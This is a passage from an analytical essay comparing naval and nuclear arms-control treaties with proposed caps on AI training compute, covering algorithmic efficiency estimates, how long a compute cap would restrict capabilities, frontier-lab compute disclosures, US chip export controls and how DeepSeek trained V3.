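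Aircraft carriers went through a similar sequence. The Washington treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned the *Ryujo* at about 8,000 tons to keep it from counting, and began building it in 1929. The London Treaty removed the lower limit before the ship was finished.

Some navies also cheated outright. The *Mogami* class was well over its declared 8,500 tons. In 1936 the Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* put in at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and the British dockyard discovered that she was over the 10,000-ton limit. No navy had a right to weigh another's ships, and the British discovered the excess only because of the explosion.

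The largest growth in q was probably in carriers. The treaty capped their tonnage, but their striking power came from aircraft, which improved greatly between the wars. The carrier planes of 1922 were slow biplanes with a short range. In December 1941, Japanese carriers launched the attack on Pearl Harbor from more than 300 kilometres away. By then a ton of carrier provided far more striking power than when the treaty set its limits, and most of the improvement came from the aircraft industry, which the treaty did not limit.

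The treaties ended for a different reason. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the Washington limits expired two years later. Huntington blames the groups that had taken control in Tokyo and would no longer accept an inferior ratio. He attributes the earlier success partly to a belief, held by many people in 1922 and particularly in the United States, that existing battleships were obsolete and the battleship had passed its peak. Governments may find it easiest to cap a unit when its importance is already declining.

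### New START and the submarine warhead fuze

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as *The End of Arms Control?* records. It was signed in 2010 and was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, so loading more used up more of the allowance. But it counted each bomber as one warhead, even though a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

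While the American warhead total was under this cap, the Navy was making its most numerous warhead, the W76, far more effective against silos. The Trident II submarine missile carries the W76, which has a yield of about 100 kilotons. Its old fuze set off the explosion at a fixed height. The American military assumes the hardest Russian silos can withstand 10,000 pounds of pressure per square inch. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the W76 must explode within about 100 metres of such a silo to destroy it. That distance is about equal to the warhead's CEP, the radius within which half of warheads are expected to land, so roughly half would succeed.

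The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude at 60 to 80 kilometres, before the air has slowed it much. A warhead that is higher than it should be at that point will overshoot, so the fuze uses the measurement to set the height of the explosion. Planners also move the aim point about one CEP beyond the silo so that more warheads pass over it. A warhead that would have hit the ground too far past the silo instead explodes above it, close enough to destroy it.

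According to Kristensen and colleagues, this raises the chance of destroying the hardest silos to 86%, about what three warheads with the old fuze would achieve. Against targets built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, the chance rises from 83% to 99%. The warheads' yield (Y) and accuracy (CEP) have not changed, so K as usually calculated stays the same. The formula for K was designed to measure capability, but it does not capture this improvement because it is based on the assumption that a warhead explodes where it lands.

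In early 2017, Russia had 136 missile silos, and the United States had 506 warheads with the new fuze on its submarines. Two of these warheads per silo, or 272 in all, would destroy about 98% of the silos if every missile worked. With the old fuze, the same result would take about six warheads per silo, or 816, far more than the 506 on board. Kristensen and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which the US defence and energy departments foresaw that a better fuze would let the Navy carry fewer warheads and still be more effective against its targets.

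As with MIRV, the programme began before the treaty, so New START cannot have caused it. The Navy received its first refitted warhead in February 2009, more than a year before the two presidents signed New START. An earlier treaty, START II, did contribute to the programme. Signed in 1993, it would have forced the Air Force to retire the MX, its best missile for destroying silos. The Navy had only 400 of its own larger warheads for that job, and it chose to make the W76 able to destroy silos too.

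Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warhead, stood by its statement that the refit "does not provide new military capabilities", which American policy at the time ruled out. But the magazine found Pentagon budget papers that describe the fuze as adding an efficient ability to destroy hard targets. Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile programme, had written in 1997 that the original fuze could threaten only urban and industrial targets. The threefold gain is an outside estimate that depends on how hard the silos are, but the official papers leave little doubt that the refit made the warhead better at destroying hard targets.

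Acton's *ReImagining Arms Control* describes the renewed arms race between the United States and Russia as "largely qualitative so far", though it could soon become quantitative. The N × q model would predict a qualitative race while N is capped. Russia put part of its effort into a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, new kinds of weapon that New START's counting rules did not cover.

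### Limits that better weapons did not outrun

In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) recalls that only a couple of years earlier many well-known strategists, including the economist Thomas Schelling, had been predicting the end of arms control. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

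The INF Treaty set N at zero, so the product of N and q was zero however large q became. The Soviet SS-20 carried three MIRVs and the American Pershing II was extremely accurate, but such improvements made no difference once the missiles were banned. A total ban was also simpler to check, because a single missile of a banned type was a violation regardless of how many warheads it carried.

A ban of this kind still depends on its definition and on who has signed it. The INF Treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and both countries kept and improved those. In 2012 Russia tested its new RS-26 missile at a range of about 5,800 kilometres, just above the treaty's upper limit. China, which had never signed, built large numbers of the missiles that the other two had given up. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in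 2019. The ban had lasted three decades when alleged cheating and a rival outside the agreement ended it.

Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. They add that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, a point similar to Huntington's remark about battleships. The INF Treaty is some evidence against this explanation, since the missiles it abolished were modern, expensive and recently deployed.

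They also describe a ban without a numerical limit, an international protocol that forbids laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol does not limit a laser's power or any other technical characteristic, so more powerful lasers do not make it obsolete. It has held so far, although armies may never have wanted such weapons very much.

Better technology did not undermine the ABM Treaty of 1972 either, even though that treaty permitted some weapons. After a 1974 amendment, each side could have one site with up to 100 interceptor missiles. The negotiators also blocked the obvious ways of getting more out of each launcher by banning rapid-reload launchers, launchers that could fire several interceptors at once, and MIRVs on interceptors. These rules lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted a larger defence.

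## How capability rises under a fixed limit on training compute

The negotiators of the ABM Treaty could list the ways to get more out of an interceptor launcher, and they banned each one. A similar list for AI training would be much longer, and most of the items on it are ordinary research. A compute cap limits N, the number of operations in a training run. The capability a developer gets from each operation, q, depends on the model's design, the data, and what the developer does with the model after the main run.

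### Where the gains come from

A count of operations measures how much arithmetic a developer did, but not how well the model's design used it. The largest known gain from design came with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, read a text one fragment at a time and kept a running summary, while a transformer compares all the fragments in a passage at once. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that at large scale a transformer needs a tenth to a fiftieth of the compute an LSTM needs for the same result.

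Another design, called mixture of experts, divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. This lets a developer add parameters without adding many operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 this way. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,000 chips.

Better data also raises capability without raising the count of training operations. Training on a fragment of spam takes as many operations as training on a fragment of a textbook, so developers filter out poor text, repeat good text and use existing models to write new examples. This preparation can take a lot of compute. The EU's count includes the part used to generate synthetic data, but California's does not.

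*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, has some of the clearest figures on what reinforcement learning adds. It compares each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text before post-training, with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of 0.902 to 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, and their scores rise from 130 to 140.

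Nearly all of that improvement came after pretraining. A count that covered only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024, would have missed it. The American and European rules count reinforcement learning operations too, but they weight each one the same as a pretraining operation, even when it adds far more ability.

Part of the rise from GPT-4o to o3 also came from longer reasoning at inference. Models like o1 write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can let them write more, or run the same question many times and keep the best answer. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each fragment of text it writes. For a model with a trillion parameters, writing 100,000 fragments takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is one five-hundred-millionth of 10²⁶. Because the thresholds now in law don't count inference, a developer could make every answer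 ten times as long without changing the declared training compute.

Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of longer reasoning, because the two arrived together. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared, with a jump and then a trend two to three times as steep on some measures. It found no speed-up on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If that is right, some of the gain in q since 2024 is specific to the tasks developers trained for.

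The last item is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student learns from worked answers instead of raw text, so it needs far fewer operations than it would on its own. A count of the student's training compute leaves out the teacher's. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train each model, both runs are below 10²⁶, although the student has drawn on 1.8 × 10²⁶. Distillation also spreads ability between companies and countries, since anyone who can put enough questions to a strong model can collect its answers.

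### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers cannot observe q directly, so they usually estimate it as the growth in capability that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In AI, the remainder includes better designs, data and training methods, along with any errors in the figures for compute or capability.

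An influential early estimate for language models is in Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted the results of many language models to a scaling law of this form:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, P is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large P and D become. The other four numbers come from the fit. In the main version, A and B effectively shrink from year to year, so a model trained later has a lower prediction error than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of data. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year.

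Other methods gave similar estimates for a while. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares this result with two others. The first is a gain of about three times a year, calculated from the falling price of using open models, whose parameters anyone can download, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The second is a guess of about four times a year in 2025 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year.

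Later work based on benchmarks has produced higher figures. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of about six times a year. Few models have been tested on the same benchmarks, so the method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark that together best fit all the scores. This puts every model on one scale, which makes it possible to compare how much compute a given capability took in different years.

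As a check, the paper also looks for individual models that matched an earlier model with less compute. The yearly saving ranges from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable", partly because a short gap between two models can turn an ordinary improvement into an absurd yearly rate. If a model needs a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, the yearly saving works out to 5¹², or about 244 million times.

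Published estimates of efficiency gains now range from about 3 to about 60 times a year. The highest come from comparing new models with older ones that used more compute and got similar benchmark scores. These are probably too high as measures of general efficiency, because newer models are more likely to have seen test questions in training and to have been tuned for well-known tests. Many have also had reasoning training, which improves scores on mathematics and programming more than it improves some other abilities. The lower estimates are probably too low, because they are based on pretraining error, which leaves out improvements made after pretraining. For a rule about what a finished model can do, the true figure is likely to be above 3, and 6 is a reasonable central estimate.

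### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments suggest that an improvement can be worth more in a large training run than in a small one, but all these yearly figures treat it as a fixed multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to reconstruct, part by part, the 22,000-fold gain over a decade that it takes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, and at first fell short by a factor of at least 290. Much of the missing gain appeared when it compared LSTMs and transformers at several scales. The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage is larger in larger training runs.

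Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical training budget for 2023, the gain from switching to transformers is a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, which researchers at DeepMind worked out in 2022, contributes another factor of 3.7. Improvements that work equally well at every scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,360, and the transformer accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

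Ho and colleagues had considered this possibility in 2024. An advantage that grows with scale would change the exponents α and β in their formula, so they let the exponents vary over time and found that the change was negligible. But they were fitting published models that differed in many ways at once, and their data could hardly distinguish a change in the exponents from a change in A and B. The later experiments are better evidence on this point because they varied one design at a time.

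In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether capabilities could still advance if governments restricted access to compute. They divided innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI describes tests in which methods of the second kind helped small models little and sometimes made them worse. Most of these methods would still help under a cap near the level of today's largest training runs, but many would not under a much lower cap.

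A cap also stops one source of growth in q, because methods that become more valuable as compute rises stop gaining once compute stops rising. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company had trained the second model with only 10²⁵ operations, as a cap might require, the 2025 methods could have matched it with 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the gain would have been 2.5 times.

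Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much in that time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sketches an extreme case in which the correction is total. In that case, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to make use of them. After that, no better method helps until compute grows again, so a cap on compute would stop capability from rising indefinitely. This does not match the experience of 2026.

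### What the companies disclosed in 2026

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fell below the threshold in the three American state laws.

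IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish drew the same conclusion. He said a rule based only on 10²⁶ operations could miss some powerful models, and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Estimates of how many models exceed a threshold, such as Kumar and Manning's, may therefore be too high. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their figures.

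The statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more. It covers "most" of the year's models and some that advanced the frontier, which may not include the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, replied to backslashN that the wording is consistent with more than 10²⁶ operations for the Mythos and Fable models and probably for Opus 5.5. He gave a hypothetical example in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods developed since then make each operation three times as effective. A new model at Fable 5's level would then take 10²⁶. He expects a model at the level of Fable 5.2 to need more than that.

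According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on each run does not restrict most of that compute.

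Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The losses are logarithms of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next fragment of text. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The analysis left out an unreleased model with an even lower loss.

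We cannot derive a growth rate for q from these figures because they plot loss against release date, not compute, and so do not distinguish a larger training run from a better method. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden change has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and used compute that it could not use well before. If so, the steep slope would be a jump and should flatten.

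Anthropic's losses fit a view closer to gw's. They are on a different scale from OpenAI's, but each company's rate can be compared with its own past. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a fall of about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, has a loss of 0.237. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225. If that model is included, the loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year since April, roughly twice the earlier rate. A general breakthrough in pretraining that every leading company shared would probably have changed Anthropic's curve more than this.

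Progress has also sped up at different times at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The likely cause, according to nostalgebraist, is that each company in turn adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, instead credits most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI systems that help with the research, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives more weight to the growing supply of compute for experiments.

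The dispute matters for a cap because a one-time jump in capability calls for a different response than a steady trend. After MIRV, warheads per missile stopped rising once the missiles were full. Reinforcement learning may have been such a jump, and its gains may be partly used up. AI systems that improve AI research would produce growth that lasts longer and perhaps speeds up.

### How long a cap lasts

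The estimates can be turned into a rough lifetime for a cap. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs R times as much compute as the cap allows today, and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it needs R / gᵗ times the cap. It fits under the cap when that ratio reaches 1, which gives

t = ln R / ln g

If a capability initially needs ten times the compute cap, it fits under the cap after about 2.1 years when the compute it needs falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), and after about 1.3 years when the factor is 6 (g = 6).

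| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Needs 10 times the cap today | Needs 100 times | Needs 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Because of the logarithm, a stricter cap lasts only a little longer. Lowering the cap tenfold adds 2.1 years at g = 3, however strict it already was. Governments would also have to know R, but until some model has an ability, nobody can say with confidence how much compute it will take.

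A jump in q immediately shortens the lifetime. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If developers made these improvements only after the cap took effect, a fivefold gain would cut R from 10 to 2, and the capability would fit under the cap after about seven and a half months at g = 3. With a twentyfold gain, it would fit immediately.

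The growth rate g may also change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can use a better training method in their next run, and that much of the work of finding such methods is intellectual labour that AI may take over fairly early. If g were 3 in the first year and 6 afterwards, a capability that initially needed ten times the cap would fit under it after 1.7 years instead of 2.1.

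Two other considerations lengthen the estimated lifetime. First, g may fall once compute stops growing. With Davidson's invented numbers, it falls from 3.3 to 2.5, which raises the lifetime for R = 10 from 1.9 to 2.5 years. Second, most estimates of g come from models that caught up with an earlier, larger model. Their developers already knew that the goal was possible, had often read how someone else had reached it, and could sometimes distil a stronger model. If a cap applied to every developer in the world, nobody would have built the larger model, and the first to reach the capability would have to do it without that help. The highest estimates of g rely most on catching up, so they are the least suitable for this formula. A cap in one country would not have the same effect, since developers there could learn from models trained elsewhere.

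A cap seems more likely to keep a capability that needs ten times the permitted compute out of reach for one to three years than for five or ten. The launcher freeze was set to last five years, and American warheads on missiles more than tripled between 1970 and 1975. If g is 6, ability per operation would grow about 7,800-fold in five years. The two figures measure different things, and a 7,800-fold saving in compute does not make a model 7,800 times as useful. But at that rate, negotiators could not expect a cap left unchanged for five years to restrict capability as much at the end as at the start.

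### Whether a cap still holds back the frontier

A cap can expire in this sense and still have slowed progress. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The first is an access effect, in which more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, and the second is a performance effect, in which the same spending buys a better model than before.

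In one simple model, AI developers fall into three groups: companies that spend heavily to lead the field, companies that spend moderately, and individuals or academics with small budgets. When a new ability first becomes possible, only the heavy spenders can train a model with it. As methods improve, the middle group can do it too, and eventually almost anyone can. By then the heavy spenders have used the same improvements to build something better. Greater efficiency therefore does not by itself let small developers overtake large ones, and the developers with the most compute are usually the first to reach the most advanced abilities, including dangerous ones.

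This supports a cap, because a cap removes the extra compute that the leaders would otherwise use to move ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year (g = 3), the leading models' effective compute, meaning operations multiplied by efficiency, grows fifteenfold a year without a cap and threefold with one. Developers starting at the level of the cap would then reach a capability that needs ten times as much compute after about ten months without the cap and 2.1 years with it, a delay of about 15 months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year (g = 6), the delay shrinks to about seven months. For a capability that needs 1,000 times the compute allowed by the cap, the delay is 3.7 years at g = 3 and 1.8 years at g = 6.

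Whether such a delay is worth having depends on how much extra compute improves a model. MIT IDE (2026), a brief from the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy, argues that the improvement is diminishing. It predicts that "meek" models, which developers train with modest resources, will approach the performance of the best ones. Scaling laws give some reason to think so. If the reducible part of a model's error falls with the 0.05th power of compute, which is close to what early studies of language models found, a leader with ten times as much effective compute as a follower has 11% less of this error. As both improve, the leader keeps the 11% advantage if it still has ten times the compute, but the absolute difference in error shrinks.

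If extra compute makes models only slightly better, a cap does little to hold back the frontier. Pilz and colleagues accept a version of this for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as recognizing handwritten digits, where the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. But they doubt that most uses of AI are near such a ceiling, and they add that a small advantage can decide the outcome when the aim is to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. A slightly lower error can also allow a model to complete a long task that it would otherwise fail.

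The work on scale is another reason to doubt the prediction. If the best methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, progress in algorithms widens the leaders' advantage, and small models catch up more slowly than an average growth rate implies. The leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, whereas Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. For both reasons, a cap on the largest runs is more useful than the MIT brief suggests, as long as the cap is low enough to constrain them.

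Neither point stops the access effect. At g = 3, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations, or about a year's work for 10,000 A100 chips, would take a year's work for 1,000 of those chips after 2.1 years and for 100 after 4.2. Better chips would reduce the number needed further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to watch a growing share of the world's compute, or start by watching a large share. backslashN applies this to Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement under which developers would publish their improvements in method. The plan rests on the premise that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use those improvements, which is harder to defend given the disclosure that frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations.

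## Chip limits and the record of US export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issues the rules. No country has agreed to cap its AI chips, so these rules are the closest real-world test so far of a limit on computing hardware.

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), describes the main control as "unilateral". China never accepted it, and the United States put no limit on itself. Both sides had something to lose if SALT I collapsed, whereas a Chinese company that gets around the American rules breaks no promise. The controls also restrict how powerful each chip can be (capability per unit, q), whereas SALT I limited the number of units (N). For years, Chinese companies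 could buy as many permitted chips as they liked.

An agreed cap would need far more access than export controls do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an international body that would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, monitor production, and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If it sampled one device in a thousand, it would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. The American officials who enforce export controls have no such access in China.

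### The A800 and H800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two tests, one of which measured processing power. A chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, so the rule multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reached with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

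The other test set a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links leave the chips idle while they wait for data.

By Nvidia's published ratings, the A100 scored 4,992 for processing power and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, scored about 15,800, with links at 900. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, which had the same processing power as the originals but links at only 400. The H800 had more than three times the processing power named in the rule, but Nvidia could sell it freely because its links were slower than the rule's second threshold. Like the guns of the *Mogami* cruisers, it was designed to fit the wording of a limit.

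### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. In October 2023 it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it was dropping the interconnect test. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The 4,800 threshold, renamed total processing performance (TPP), now applied by itself, and both the A800 and the H800 exceeded it.

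Under that test alone, a buyer could have replaced each banned chip with several small ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore adds a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. If a designer splits a chip with a TPP of 6,400 and a density of 8 into four equal parts, each part has a TPP of only 1,600 but still has a density of 8, so all four need licences. To get the density below 5.92, the designer has to spread the same processing power over more silicon, which costs more.

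Sellers of somewhat weaker chips had to notify the Bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer. This rule began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside it, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing power, but its links to other chips ran at full speed and its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed largely determines how quickly a model generates its answers, so the H20 was poor for training but good for inference, including the long reasoning that developers were beginning to use to improve their models.

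### The rules from 2024 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) set up worldwide licensing for chips and added a control on the parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

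US policy on individual chips changed several times in 2025. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 interview *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20 to China in April and reversed the decision in July. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if it paid the government a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory.

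The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The Bureau now considers case by case whether to license chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, where it used to presume refusal. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 2022 threshold. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The rule also bars an exporter from sending China more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States, so the allowance grows with American sales.

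Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid the chip rules by renting computing power. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. But McGuire pointed out that DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud without breaking any law.

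The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips on 15 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for these chips since 19 November if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule counts linked data centres as one. It also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and repeals most of the 2025 framework.

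Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. The Bureau has thus moved from rating single chips to adding up the performance a customer can use. It could replace its first interconnect test after a year because it needed nobody's consent, whereas the change from counting launchers to counting warheads took nineteen years.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, about a year after the United States restricted sales of the H800. The company reported training the model on 2,048 of these chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours in total. Pretraining took 2.664 million, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million. It stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news reports treated it as the cost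 of the whole project.

McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought the number of chips was much too low, and mentioned private speculation that the real cost was around $500 million. That figure may be right for DeepSeek's total spending, but the hours reported for the final training run are believable. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each fragment of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. At six operations per parameter used per fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported time, each H800 had to perform about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of its rated 16-bit speed.

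DeepSeek trained V3 with an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B because V3 needed an eleventh of the operations. Most of that saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. V3 did as well as Llama or better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. Llama, released five months before V3, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every fragment. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion fragments, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a reported 30.84 million hours on unrestricted H100s. By the same arithmetic, each of Meta's chips also performed about 340 trillion operations per second.

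DeepSeek's other methods helped it reach normal speed on a chip with slow links. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips holding different sub-networks constantly exchange fragments of text. DeepSeek sent each fragment to at most four servers, scheduled these transfers to overlap with calculation, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage them. It also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers but kept higher precision for the steps where rounding errors do the most harm. In trials on smaller models, the prediction error was within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

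### Whether scarcity caused the savings

The work on transfers between chips was probably a response to the export controls. DeepSeek used H800s, whose links Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the 2022 rule, and wrote software to hide the delay. A company with H100s would have had less reason to write such software. But it mainly made up for the slower links, bringing an H800 to about the speed that Meta got from an H100.

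The mixture-of-experts design, which saved far more, did not depend on the controls. Google researchers had used it in language models since 2017, and the French company Mistral released a successful mixture-of-experts model in 2023. Training with 8-bit numbers was possible because Nvidia had designed the H100 for it, and Nvidia sold that chip to all permitted buyers. Before October 2022, algorithmic efficiency was already rising about threefold per year.

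Meta had plenty of chips and deliberately kept to a simpler design than mixture of experts because it thought training would be more stable. A company with a tenth of the hardware could not have made that choice, which is some evidence that scarcity pushes companies toward mixture of experts. But Meta switched to the method with Llama 4 in April 2025, without any export control forcing it to. Scarcity may have led DeepSeek to adopt the method on a large scale earlier than it otherwise would have.

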